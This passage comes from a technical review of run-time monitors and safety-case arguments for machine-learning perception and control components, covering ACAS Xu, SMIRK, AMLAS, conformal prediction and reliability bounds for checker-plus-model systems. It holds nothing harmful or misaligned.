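| Corruption | Network's error rate | Out-of-distribution: safety gain | Out-of-distribution: availability cost | Out-of-model-scope: safety gain | Out-of-model-scope: availability cost |
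|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe noise | 0.816 | 0.816 | 0.184 | 0.047 | 0.085 |
| Medium defocus blur | 0.421 | 0.421 | 0.579 | 0.094 | 0.116 |
| Severe fog | 0.293 | 0.281 | 0.666 | 0.080 | 0.090 |
| Medium frosted blur | 0.386 | 0.060 | 0.134 | 0.062 | 0.108 |

The out-of-distribution monitor stopped every error under severe noise and medium defocus blur by rejecting every image. This was sensible for severe noise, where the network misclassified four out of five images, but under defocus blur it also discarded the 58% of images that the network had classified correctly. Under frosted blur, the monitor rejected only about 19% of images, as it had with clean ones, and caught less than a sixth of the errors. Frosted blur may leave the four measured properties within their usual ranges.

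The out-of-model-scope monitor caught only 6% of the errors under severe noise. Dario and colleagues explain that such monitors depend on the network, so whatever disturbs the network can affect them too. A simpler reason may be that the monitor examines the values behind each predicted box, and may have nothing to examine if the network misses the runway altogether. Dario and colleagues recommend running the out-of-distribution monitor first to remove obviously corrupted images, and leaving the finer decisions to the out-of-model-scope monitor.

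They accept a high rejection rate for corrupted images because such images are rare in practice. The design domain also requires rejecting images taken in fog. Rejecting ordinary images is harder to justify, and they conclude that availability is still too low for deployment in safety-critical systems.

### Errors that matter

In the runway figures, a slightly misplaced box counts as much as a missed runway. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, show how much results can change when only hazardous errors count. They tested monitors that use the weather, road type, time of day and image quality to try to predict whether a network will miss an object in images from car cameras. In one evaluation they counted every missed object as an error, and in the other they counted only errors that could make the car hit a stopped car ahead.

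The network missed an object in roughly 40 to 48% of the images, but only 0.4 to 0.6% contained a hazardous miss, which implies about ten hazardous misses among some 2,300 test images. These figures are rough ranges because the published safety gain and residual hazard add up to different totals for different monitors, although the total should depend only on the network.

Salvi and colleagues' own monitor learns rules that a person can read. It groups similar operating conditions and labels each group as reliable or unreliable. One of its two unreliable groups, for example, represents dark, low-contrast images of city streets on clear nights. Salvi and colleagues excluded both groups from the design domain before they tested the monitor:

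| Monitor, hazardous errors only | Safety gain | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0015 | 0.431 |
| Neural network | 0.0048 | 0.769 |
| Readable rules | 0.0 | 0.032 |

They conclude that their monitor can protect the car without much loss of availability, and attribute its low safety gain to how few hazards remain inside the restricted design domain. But its safety gain was zero, meaning it stopped none of the hazardous misses in the test. The neural network monitor stopped most of them, but also rejected more than three-quarters of all images. When hazardous errors are this rare, a monitor that learns to predict every error will mostly reject images whose errors are harmless.

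### A threshold with a guarantee

Most monitors need a threshold, and the thresholds in these experiments do not guarantee any particular error rate. Conformal prediction, which Dario and colleagues list among the methods based on uncertainty, offers a limited guarantee. Instead of a single class, the classifier outputs a set of classes that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. Suppose a developer wants a probability of 90% for a road-sign classifier:

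1. The developer collects 99 labelled images that played no part in the training.
2. For each image, the network converts its class scores into positive confidences that add up to 1, and the developer writes down the confidence in the correct class.
3. The developer sorts the 99 confidences from highest to lowest and uses the 90th as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.15.
4. In operation, the output set contains every class with a confidence of at least 0.15.

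If the network gives a new image a confidence of 0.60 for "stop", 0.30 for "give way" and 0.10 for all other classes together, the set contains "stop" and "give way". A monitor that accepts only images with single-class sets would reject this image, but it would accept one with a confidence of 0.93 for "stop".

The guarantee comes from a ranking argument. If the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, its confidence in the correct class is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% probability of being among the top 90, in which case it is at least 0.15 and the set contains the correct class. In general, with $n$ images and an acceptable miss rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the confidence in place $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ from the top. The argument works for any network, even if its confidences are not accurate probabilities.

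However, the guarantee is an average over all images, including those that the monitor rejects. Out of 1,000 images, about 100 may have sets that omit the correct class. If 600 of the sets contain a single class, all 100 misses could be among these, and one in six accepted outputs would be wrong. The misses could also be concentrated in one class. If stop signs make up 5% of the images, the sets could omit "stop" for every one of them without breaking the guarantee. The guarantee is also an average over possible choices of the 99 images, so an unlucky choice can produce a threshold that causes more misses than intended.

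The ranking argument fails if the new images come from a different source, such as a foggy road or another country. It also gives little assurance about a single approach to a junction, since a car may take twenty images of the same dirty sign and get the same wrong set each time. Guaranteeing a lower miss rate takes more labelled images, at least 999 for one in 1,000 and 999,999 for one in a million. A lower miss rate also means a lower threshold, so more sets contain several classes and the monitor rejects more images.

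### SMIRK: an input monitor in a safety case

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for a learnt component with an input monitor. SMIRK is a simulator-only demonstrator that brakes automatically for pedestrians. When its radar finds an object less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, the monitor examines that part of the image, and simple rules check whether the result is physically plausible (for example, a pedestrian should be on the ground). The car brakes only if the combined confidence is high enough.

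The monitor is meant to prevent "ghost braking", in which the car brakes for something that is not a pedestrian. Borg and colleagues rate a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard, but the driver can still brake in that case, while a driver has almost no chance to counteract a sudden unnecessary stop.

The monitor uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to about 3% of its size and then tries to reconstruct it. The autoencoder was trained mainly on images of pedestrians, so it should reconstruct them better than other objects. The monitor rejects an image if the mean squared difference between the original and the reconstruction exceeds 0.004. At this threshold, the number of validation images it rejected roughly matched the number of outliers among them. Borg and colleagues switched the monitor off for objects closer than 10 metres, where it was unreliable. Once the monitor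 has rejected an object, it continues to reject that object regardless of later images.

An independent team tested the network and the monitor on images that the developers had not used:

| Measure | Limit | Network alone | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Sequences of five images with at least two misses, within 80 m | 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

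The network alone produced too many false detections to meet this requirement, so the safety case depends on the monitor. The monitor rejected all the cubes and pyramids in the test. Most of the remaining false detections were inaccurate boxes around distant children.

The last limit differs between the written requirement, which allows at most 1% of sequences to contain two or more misses, and the test results, which use 3%. With the monitor, the system meets only the 3% limit.

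The monitor also caused 2,762 additional misses, all within 50 metres of the car. Of these, 2,546 were images of a construction worker, the only adult man in this part of the data. The network alone missed him in 54 of about 67,600 images, and adding the monitor raised this to 2,600. The additional detections it rejected were correct, but he looked too different from the people in the training images, who all wore casual or business clothes.

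In the simulated drives, these misses did no visible harm. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, four of which involved the construction worker, and avoided a collision in 23. It never braked in the 13 scenarios with basic shapes. But the test was small and the simulated world very simple, with clear daylight, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that the non-pedestrian objects varied little. Rejecting a pyramid is weak evidence that the monitor would reject a bin bag or a deer. Because the monitor never re-evaluates an object, a single wrong rejection on a real road could prevent braking for the rest of the encounter.

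### What to do after a rejection

The simplest response to a rejected input is to keep using the last accepted output. In Salvi and colleagues' scenario, a tracker does this for missed detections. It keeps a stopped car in its output through nine missed images, and five more misses lead to a crash. At ten images a second, the 14 misses span 1.4 seconds. Holding the output helps here because the car continues to treat the obstacle as present. Holding a "clear road" output is dangerous, because the car will not react to a pedestrian who steps out in the meantime. Successive images also share the same light and dirt on the lens, so rejections tend to come in runs, and the system needs a time limit for holding an output.

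Another option is to continue with reduced performance. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, grade the response by the classifier's likely accuracy in the current conditions. They add different combinations of haze and blur to images of road signs, measure the classifier's accuracy for each combination, and train a second network to predict the level of accuracy from an image. In their example, the car drives normally if the predicted accuracy is above 70%. Between 40 and 70%, it limits its top speed, which gives it time to collect more images before acting. Below 40%, it stops or hands over to a person. These thresholds are illustrative, and a classifier that misreads almost 30% of images could be acceptable only if the car combines several images before it acts. Slowing down does not help if every further image has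 the same fault. It can also cause a rear-end collision on a motorway, and a landing aircraft cannot slow down much without losing lift.

Stopping is safe for a car on an empty street but not on a level crossing or in the fast lane. The nearest equivalent for a landing aircraft is to abandon the approach and climb. This is a normal manoeuvre, but it uses fuel, and whatever caused the rejection, such as sunlight or a camera fault, may cause another on the next attempt. The system can instead switch to an assured fallback if it has one that can still recover from the current state.

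Handing over to a person works well when there is time. If a monitor rejects a classifier's reading of a routine scan, a radiologist can examine the scan the same day. A driver who has to take over a car may need several seconds to understand the situation, and at 30 metres per second the car travels 150 metres in five seconds. Salvi and colleagues warn that monitors with many false alarms lead to frequent requests to take over. Drivers may then start to ignore these requests. SMIRK leaves the braking to the driver after a rejection but has no interface for telling the driver, which is reasonable only if the driver is already watching the road.

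A system can combine these responses, for example by holding the last output for half a second and then braking. The developer has to include the delay in the stopping distance. The car in the earlier dry-road example needed 33.3 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. Waiting half a second adds 10 metres, so the car can safely hold the output only if it has at least 43.3 metres of clear road ahead when the system rejects the input.

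## Where the run-time layer enters the safety argument

A run-time layer strengthens an assurance case only by supporting particular claims, and the evidence it needs depends on those claims. For example, a rule that corrects ACAS Xu advisories could justify a weaker requirement for the network. Alternatively, the developer could treat the network and the rule as one component and verify them together.

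### The six stages of AMLAS

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, describe a University of York method in which developers build the safety case for a learnt component while they build the component. AMLAS provides argument patterns, which are ready-made structures of claims with blanks for the details of the system. Borg and colleagues, who used it for SMIRK, put its output at 34 pieces of safety evidence. Paterson and colleagues illustrate the six stages with a detector for stop signs:

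| Stage | Claim it supports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The component meets the safety requirements that the system design gives it, in the defined environment | Detect a stop sign in 95% of images taken within 80 metres of it |
| 2. Requirements | The requirements for the model preserve the intent of those for the component | Mean average precision of at least 0.90, across set ranges of rain, fog, glare and damage to the sign |
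| 3. Data | The data are sufficient to develop and verify the model | Remove signs that do not occur in the UK from images taken in Germany, and add synthetic images of heavy rain |
| 4. Learning | The development of the model is sufficient | Log each design choice, and compare candidate models on internal test data |
| 5. Verification | The model meets its requirements on data that played no part in its development | Test difficult combinations, such as fog with a partly hidden sign |
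| 6. Deployment | The component still meets its requirements once it is part of the system | Repeat the tests on the car's own computer, which stores the network's weights less precisely |

The 95% in the first row comes from an analysis of the whole car. The developer decides how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, for example by comparing the car with a careful human driver, and then works out how many images the car will take of each sign and how much distance it needs to stop.

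The second stage is a weak point in the example. Mean average precision combines missed signs, false detections and inaccurate positions into one score. A detector could reach 0.90 with very few false detections and still miss more than 5% of the signs. Paterson and colleagues therefore require the developer to show that the chosen threshold guarantees that the original requirements are met, and they list how to define precise metrics as one of the method's open questions.

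AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component, so the developer needs other guidance for the rest of the system. *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, by Picardi, Paterson and colleagues, places the claim about the model in a system-level argument, alongside separate claims about its integration, its monitoring in operation and its updates.

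### Three points of entry

A run-time layer can enter at stage 1 as part of the system around the classifier. The developer assumes the layer will catch some errors and sets a weaker requirement for the classifier. If the car checks stop signs against a map, for example, the classifier can misread them more often at mapped junctions. The developer then needs evidence that the layer catches the errors this classifier makes and does not fail in the same situations. The layer also needs stronger assurance than the classifier, because the system now depends on it. If the layer later proves weaker than the developer assumed, the later stages will have verified the classifier against a requirement that was too lenient.

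The developer can instead make the layer part of the model and verify the combination at stage 5. AMLAS allows formal proofs at this stage, so the correction theorem can serve as evidence. But for any proof, the AMLAS pattern also requires the developer to justify that the proved properties capture the intent of the safety requirement, and that the mathematical model adequately represents the real component and its environment. The developer must also run ordinary tests on the combination, using inputs that trigger the rules. Random ACAS Xu inputs would not be enough, since very few of them trigger a rule.

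At stage 6, the layer is an integration measure. The developer has already verified the classifier, knows some of the conditions in which it fails, and adds the layer to handle them. Paterson and colleagues require a recovery mechanism, such as a switch to another component or operating mode, for when monitoring shows that the component is not meeting its requirements. The evidence must show that the list of known errors is complete enough, that the layer recognises those errors in operation, and that the recovery works. An exhaustive comparison with the lookup table can produce the list for ACAS Xu, but the list for a camera-based classifier contains only the errors that testers happened to find.

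| Point of entry | What the developer claims | Evidence that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| System design (stage 1) | The classifier needs to be less reliable because the layer catches some errors | How often the classifier and the layer fail together |
| Model (stage 5) | The classifier with the layer meets the requirement | Proof for the constraints, and tests of the combination |
| Integration (stage 6) | The layer handles the classifier's known errors | Completeness of the list, and tests of detection and recovery |

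A layer can appear at several stages, but the developer must not count its benefit twice. Suppose the car can tolerate one misread stop sign in 10,000, and the layer catches nine misreadings out of ten. At stage 1, the developer can allow the classifier one error in 1,000. If the testers at stage 5 then apply this limit to the classifier with the layer attached, a classifier that misreads one sign in 100 will pass, and the car will misread ten times as many signs as it can tolerate.

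### A worked argument for ACAS Xu

The following illustrative argument does not come from a real certification. It concerns an ACAS Xu advisor made up of the 45 published networks and the correction layer of Leino and colleagues, verified as one component. The top claim is that the advisor contributes to near mid-air collisions no more often than its safety target allows. The context is one type of unmanned aircraft, horizontal advisories only, and stated ranges of distance and speed. The layer corrects the weighted totals of the scores so that its output determines the final advisory.

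Seven claims support the top claim:

1. Constraints: the constraints are correct and sufficient for the hazards.
2. Inputs: the measurements used to test their conditions are trustworthy.
3. Algorithm: the output satisfies every constraint that applies, whenever any ranking can.
4. Code: the software implements the constraints and the algorithm.
5. Timing: the layer always finishes before the advisory is due.
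6. Abstention: the aircraft stays safe when the layer gives no output.
7. Remaining errors: wrong advisories that violate no constraint are rare enough.

The correction theorem proves only claim 3. Claims 2 to 5 together establish that every advisory the layer issues obeys the constraints in the actual encounter. Claim 1 connects the constraints to collisions, and claims 6 and 7 cover the cases where the layer gives no answer or gives one that is wrong but permitted.

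The evidence for the constraints is a hazard analysis that traces each dangerous situation to a rule, and a closed-loop analysis of whole encounters. If the developer uses the published properties, Bak and Tran's study is a rebutting defeater, because they found collisions with networks that satisfy the rule for an intruder directly ahead. The layer would not change the networks' outputs at inputs where they already obey the rules. The developer could instead use rules that always preserve an escape manoeuvre, like those that Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues derived for vertical avoidance. But if those rules are based on a model in which the aircraft responds to an advisory immediately, and the real aircraft responds two seconds late, they may permit a turn that comes too late.

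The evidence for the inputs comes from sensor tests that establish how large the measurement errors can be. The strongest defeater is that the network and the layer use the same measurements, so one error can both cause a wrong advisory and switch off the rule that forbids it. Suppose a rule applies when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away. If the sensor measures an intruder at 1,790 feet as 1,850 feet away, the layer does not apply the rule, although it should. If the distance error never exceeds 100 feet, the developer can widen the range to 1,400 to 1,900 feet, but the aircraft will then sometimes turn when the original rule would not require it. Widening the range does not protect against sensor faults that produce much larger errors, so those faults require an independent measurement.

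The developer can support the code with reviews, tests and possibly a proof that the program matches its specification. A mistake in the specification could go undetected by all three. If the developer forgot to reverse the scores of the published networks when writing it, for example, the program could match the specification perfectly and still allow "clear of conflict" to be the best advisory for an intruder directly ahead. Comparing the final advisories with the lookup table would be a good check, because the table does not depend on the developer's reading of the rule. A smaller problem is that the theorem assumes all scores are different, but a computer may round two of them to the same value, so the code needs a rule for ties.

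The timing claim needs evidence of an upper limit on the running time on the aircraft's own processor, which the published experiments do not provide. The strongest defeater is that the calculation may take longest in the most dangerous encounter, where many rules apply at once. Five advisories have only 120 possible orders, so the developer could test every order instead of running a long search through combinations of alternatives. With ten rules, this would take at most 1,200 checks. It would be a different algorithm, so the developer would need a new proof of claim 3.

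To address abstention, the developer can check in advance that the constraints never conflict. The published constraints pass this test when the state of the encounter is known exactly. The strongest defeater is uncertainty about that state. If the sensors cannot determine whether the intruder is slightly to the left or to the right, one rule may require a right turn and another a left turn, and no ranking satisfies both. The fallback could be a climb, which does not depend on which side the intruder is on. The developer would have to show that the aircraft can still climb in time and without moving towards other traffic.

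The evidence about the remaining errors comes from comparisons with the lookup table and from simulated encounters. The comparison by Boniol and colleagues is a strong defeater, since the networks they tested often disagreed with the table where it calls for a turn. The published constraints cover too little of the input space to correct most of these disagreements. The developer can reply that many of the disagreements are harmless and that the collision rate in simulation is a better measure. However, the developer would need the same evidence without the layer.

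With the published constraints, most of the safety argument depends on claim 7, and the theorem contributes little. The layer becomes more useful as the constraints cover more of the dangerous encounters, but wider coverage also makes claims 1, 5 and 6 harder to support.

### Two published cases

Damour and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by using the lookup table as the specification. Their assurance case for the hybrid ACAS Xu design is meant to show that the design meets the objectives of ARP4754A, a guidance document for developing aircraft systems. The case has 120 elements, including claims, evidence, reasoning steps and "backings", which explain why a reasoning step is reliable. The network needs evidence about how it learnt, while the check module and the table extract can follow established guidance for conventional software.

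The claim in the robustness part of the case is that the developers have identified and mitigated the situations in which the network may give a wrong advisory. Picardi and colleagues make a similar claim in one of their example arguments, but it covers only identification. Damour and colleagues identify these situations by checking the network in every box of the input space, and mitigate them by switching to the table in the boxes where the check fails. The switch is an integration measure based on an unusually complete list of errors.

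The argument depends on how correctness is defined between the table's grid points. If the table gives a strong left turn at one corner of a box and a strong right at another, both count as correct throughout the box. The proof shows that the network stays within these options, but not that each option is safe at every point. The comparison of simulated encounters is therefore important to the case, because it can show whether the differences together produce a dangerous path.

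The safety-monitor template by Bloomfield and colleagues applies to autonomous systems in general. They wrote it at Adelard, a safety consultancy, for the British defence laboratory Dstl, as part of a set that Lee and colleagues call influential. The template has recovery actions and separate guards for the environment, the system's health and the system's behaviour. It also requires a side claim justifying why the guards are sufficient in combination.

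An invented example shows why the side claim matters. A car approaches a junction in clear weather, so the environmental guard accepts the conditions. The camera and computer are working, so the health guard finds no fault. The car's speed and steering are normal, so the behaviour guard does not intervene. But the classifier has misread a stop sign as a give-way sign. Each guard has worked as intended, so more tests of the individual guards would not resolve this defeater. The developer could add a check against a map, but would then have to justify the new combination.

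In the hybrid ACAS Xu case, the table gives a reference answer for every box. A developer applying the Adelard templates to a camera has no such reference. In the template for a learnt sensor, confidence comes instead from real and simulated trials and from the development process. Bloomfield and colleagues describe their templates as scaffolding that developers have to adapt to the system and fill with their own reasoning.

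### Two criteria for acceptable risk

These cases still need a standard for how much remaining risk is acceptable. Kläs and colleagues (2021), at the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, propose splitting the top claim into two, each with its own criterion:

- The risk is as low as reasonably practicable, usually shortened to ALARP. The developer continues to add safety measures as long as they reduce the risk enough to justify their cost.
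- The risk is below a fixed quantitative target, and the developer can show this with a stated level of confidence.

Neither criterion is enough alone. Kläs and colleagues mention that a state-of-the-art classifier might misread one stop sign in 200. That error rate may be the best that is reasonably practicable, but it is not safe enough for a car that relies on the classifier to give way. Conversely, a system may meet its target even though its developer left out a cheap measure that would prevent further accidents.

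The target can come from several principles, including that the system must not add significantly to existing death rates, or that it must be at least as safe as a comparable existing system. Kläs and colleagues consider the second principle hard to apply to many learnt components, because no earlier technical system does the same job. Automated driving systems can be compared with human drivers instead.

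ACAS Xu is an exception, because the lookup table does the same job as the networks. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen's first array of small networks would fail the comparison on the collision probabilities they simulated. Their improved array would pass by only 1.4%, so the developer would have to show that the difference exceeds the simulations' statistical error.

Kläs and colleagues also assign different development activities to the two claims. Training and analysis support ALARP, because their purpose is to improve the model. Final tests support the quantitative target. In their example, the probability that the tests wrongly confirm that the target has been met must be at most 0.0001. For a target of one error in 1,000, this takes 9,206 independent trials without a failure, compared with 2,995 at 95% confidence.

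Under this division, the decision to add a correction layer supports the ALARP claim, but it supports the quantitative claim only once the developer has tested the system with the layer in place. ALARP also requires comparing costs, and the cost of the layer includes both the code and the evidence for the additional claims in the worked argument. Kläs and colleagues acknowledge that critics can attack the ALARP claim because engineers know too little about how effective the available measures are. They suggest collecting data during operation to strengthen the argument.

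### Assuring the checker or the model

In *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, Rushby proposes basing the main safety claim on a monitor. Tests cannot establish the reliability an aircraft needs, because all the aircraft of one type may fly for about a billion hours in total, and testers can manage about 100,000. For conventional software, developers supplement the tests with evidence from requirements, design and code. They lack this evidence for a learnt model, which has no explicit requirements and an opaque implementation. A monitor can have explicit requirements, such as the rules for safe flight, and checking that the aircraft follows them is much easier than flying it.

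In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) recommend treating learnt components as untrusted black boxes and checking them from outside at run time. They consider attempts to make the model itself trustworthy intrinsically difficult, and expect them to provide little credible assurance. Their longer paper, *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), develops this position from the principles of classical assurance for computer-based systems.

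Paterson and colleagues put much more weight on the model. Their sixth stage requires run-time checks, but four of the six stages concern the model's requirements, data, training and verification. They point out that developers use machine learning for tasks such as perception because these are difficult to do with conventional software. A conventional checker for the same task would be difficult to build for the same reason.

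Kläs and colleagues give an example of this problem. Forklift drivers adjust their speed and distance according to a person's movements, eye contact and gestures. To work as flexibly, a mobile robot needs a learnt component that recognises whether a person is giving way to it. A simple checker could stop the robot whenever anyone comes near, but the robot would then lose the flexibility that justified the learnt component. A checker that let the robot continue near people would also have to recognise when they are giving way.

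Rushby's best reply is that a checker often has an easier task than the system it checks. A lane-keeping system has to find the lane, while its monitor only has to check that nothing is in the way. Bansal and colleagues' lidar fallback shows that a conventional algorithm can do this with a guarantee for obstacles above a certain height. Rushby writes that such monitors would "surely" have prevented several fatal crashes, including one in which a Tesla failed to detect a lorry crossing its path. He does not test this claim, and he acknowledges that the monitor needs an unequivocal assessment of the situation and that false alarms can be dangerous.

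The reply works for obstacles but not for every hazard. If a car misses a stop sign, the road ahead may look clear until another vehicle enters the junction, and by then it may be too late to brake. A monitor that enforces "stop at stop signs" needs some way to tell that a sign is there. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, argue that a system needs an accurate model of its surroundings to act safely, and that nobody can assure the accuracy of a model built by learnt perception. This is a strong objection to trusting the classifier, and it applies equally to a monitor that relies on the same perception. In their 2025 paper, they accept that a guard for perception may itself have to use machine learning.

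Supporters of assuring the model can reply to the argument about testing by pointing out that the detector doesn't have to be extremely reliable on any single image. In the AMLAS example, the detector may miss a sign in 5% of images. If the misses were independent, it would miss the same sign in five images in a row only about three times in ten million. But dirt or glare can affect all five images, so the true figure could be much closer to 5%. The developer therefore has to measure how often the detector fails on whole sequences, and Rushby's limit applies to those tests too when the target failure rate is very low.

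How much of the safety claim a run-time checker can support depends on the hazard. For ACAS Xu, a checker can use measured distances and the lookup table, so it can support much of the claim about the network's errors. For obstacles in a car's path, lidar can support part of the claim. For the meaning of a gesture or an unmapped sign, the claim has to rest largely on learnt components. A learnt checker can still help, but Bloomfield and Rushby want such checkers to differ from the systems they monitor and to be demonstrably more reliable. To demonstrate greater reliability, a developer needs evidence about the checker's requirements, data, training and tests, the kind of evidence that AMLAS organises.

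## How much risk reduction the layer can claim

A developer who relies on a run-time layer has to estimate how much it reduces the risk. Suppose a car's classifier fails to recognise one pedestrian in 1,000, and its run-time layer overlooks one in 100 in its own tests. The probability that both miss the same pedestrian is the product of these rates, one in 100,000, only if the two fail independently. They usually don't, because a pedestrian who is hard for one to detect tends to be hard for the other.

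### Why the probabilities do not multiply

In this invented example, one pedestrian in ten appears at night, when both components do much worse:

| | Share of pedestrians | Classifier misses | Layer misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 90% | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.0000001 |
| Night | 10% | 0.0091 | 0.091 | 0.000828 |
| Overall | 100% | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.000083 |

The calculation assumes that the components fail independently within each row. Even so, they both miss the same pedestrian about 8.3 times in 100,000, more than eight times the rate given by the multiplication.

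The general formula adds a covariance to the product. Let $\theta_A(x)$ and $\theta_B(x)$ be the chances that components $A$ and $B$ fail on an input of type $x$, and let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be their averages over all inputs in use. Then

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_A\,p_B + \text{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

The covariance is positive if the two chances tend to rise and fall together. Here it is 0.000073, much larger than the product of 0.00001. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) takes the formula from earlier work on software. Experiments had shown that developers cannot assume programs fail independently, even when separate teams write them. A second program can still help a great deal, but the covariance is rarely known and hard to estimate.

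The covariance can also be negative. Suppose the layer uses lidar, which supplies its own light, and misses 0.1% of pedestrians at night but 1.1% in sunlight. Its overall miss rate is still one in 100, but both components now miss the same pedestrian only about 1.9 times in a million. Choosing a sensor with different weaknesses can therefore reduce risk more than lowering the layer's overall miss rate.

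The simplest way to avoid the problem is to test both components on the same inputs and count how many of the classifier's errors get past the layer. In the first version of the example, a million test pedestrians would produce about 1,000 classifier errors, of which the layer would miss about 83. But this takes a very large number of tests if the classifier rarely fails.

### A checker that may be perfect

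For one kind of checker, Littlewood and Rushby found a way to keep the multiplication. The idea grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant, in the early 1990s. Either of two protection systems can shut down its reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could credibly claim that it had no faults. Instead, its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when the reactor needs it, had to be at most one in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so an assessor might believe, without being certain, that its design has no faults.

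Littlewood and Rushby call a component perfect if it will never have a critical failure, however long it operates. Let $p_A$ be the complex component's probability of failure on demand, and let $p_B$ now be the probability that the simple checker is imperfect. The bound follows in four steps:

1. The system fails only if both components fail on the same demand.
2. A perfect checker never fails, so the system can fail only if the complex component fails and the checker is imperfect.
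3. In the worst case, an imperfect checker fails every time the complex component does. The probability of system failure is therefore at most the probability that the complex component fails and the checker is imperfect.
4. The checker is either perfect or imperfect for all demands alike. A difficult demand makes the complex component more likely to fail, but it cannot make the checker more likely to be imperfect. The two events are therefore independent, once $p_A$ and $p_B$ are known.

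$$P(\text{system fails}) \le p_A \times p_B$$

If the complex component fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and the checker has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the system fails on at most 1 demand in 100,000.

The multiplication gave the same answer for the pedestrians, but the "one in 100" has a different meaning here. If 100 equally skilled teams built the checker by the same process, about 99 of the checkers would never fail. The pedestrian layer is known to miss one pedestrian in 100, so it is certainly imperfect. Its $p_B$ is therefore 1, and the bound shows no risk reduction from the layer.

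The bound also requires that each component can bring the system to a safe state by itself, and that the two share almost no parts. A fault in a shared sensor could disable both at once.

### When the probabilities are uncertain

In practice, an assessor does not know $p_A$ and $p_B$ exactly, and one piece of evidence may change both estimates. If the complex component fails a test because the developers misunderstood a requirement, for example, they may have built the same misunderstanding into the checker. Littlewood and Rushby set aside a probability $C$ for such common faults and assume that the system always fails if there is one. With $P_A$ and $P_B$ as the assessor's estimates in the absence of common faults, the bound becomes

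$$C + (1 - C) \times P_A \times P_B$$

They suggest 0.00001 for $C$, in line with a limit that British nuclear assessors use for common causes. With 0.001 for $P_A$ and 0.01 for $P_B$, the result is about 0.00002, or one failure in 50,000 demands. Lowering both estimates to 0.0001 would reduce their product to one in 100 million, but $C$ would keep the total just above one in 100,000. To support a stronger claim, the developer would need better evidence about shared requirements and sensors.

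Littlewood and Rushby consider values of $P_B$ from one in 100 to one in 10,000 credible, but they acknowledge that nobody has experience assessing the probability of imperfection. The evidence would come from a simple design, a formal specification, a proof that the code meets it, and tests that produce no failures. If the checker fails even once in the final tests, the claim no longer holds and the developer has to replace the whole checker.

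They also describe a later method by Littlewood and Povyakalo that makes no assumption about how the two beliefs are related. If an assessor is 95% confident that $p_A$ is below one in 10,000, and 90% confident that $p_B$ is too, the probability that at least one of these beliefs is wrong is at most 5% plus 10%, or 15%. The assessor can therefore be 85% confident that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands.

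Perfection is also hard to establish by testing, since a long run without failures could mean that the checker is perfect or only that it fails extremely rarely. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, therefore ask only for a "quasi-perfect" checker, whose probability of failure on demand is at most some tiny number $\varepsilon$. With $p_B$ as the probability that the checker falls short of this standard, the bound is

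$$P(\text{system fails}) \le \varepsilon(1 - p_B) + p_A\,p_B$$

The choice of $\varepsilon$ depends on how often the system will need the checker. A reactor that needs it twice a year for 50 years will need it 100 times, so an $\varepsilon$ of one in 10,000 gives a 99% chance that the checker never fails. A fleet of cars that meets 100 million pedestrians would need an $\varepsilon$ of one in 10 billion for the same chance.

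In one example, Zhao and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ at one in 10 million. The assessor is 95% confident that $p_A$ is below one in 100,000, and 95% confident that $p_B$ is below one in 100. This gives at least 90% confidence that the system fails less than about twice in 10 million demands. But the same beliefs guarantee only that the average probability of failure is below about 0.05, because the remaining 5% doubts allow for a system that fails every time. If the assessor can also rule out a $p_A$ above one in 1,000 and a $p_B$ above one in ten, the limit on the average falls to about five in a million. A confidence level can make a system look much safer than the average does, but the expected number of accidents depends on the average.

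Failure-free tests strengthen the quasi-perfect claim slowly. In another illustration, with an $\varepsilon$ of one in a million, the upper limit on $p_B$ starts at 0.10, falls to 0.047 after 1,000 such tests and to 0.025 after 100,000, and becomes negligible only after ten million.

### The cost of needless activation

A checker can also act when nothing is wrong. Littlewood and Rushby include this risk in their analysis of monitored systems, in which one component operates continuously and a simple monitor raises an alarm if it detects a failure. They limit the risk per hour to

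$$H_1\,(M_1 + F_A P_1) + H_2\,(M_2 + F_B P_2)$$

- $H_1$ is the harm from an undetected failure, and $H_2$ is the harm from a needless alarm.
- $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the rates of undetected failures and needless alarms caused by shared parts, such as sensors.
- $F_A$ is the operating component's failure rate.
- $F_B$ is the rate of needless alarms if the monitor is imperfect in that respect.
- $P_1$ is the probability that the monitor can miss a failure, and $P_2$ is the probability that it can raise a needless alarm.

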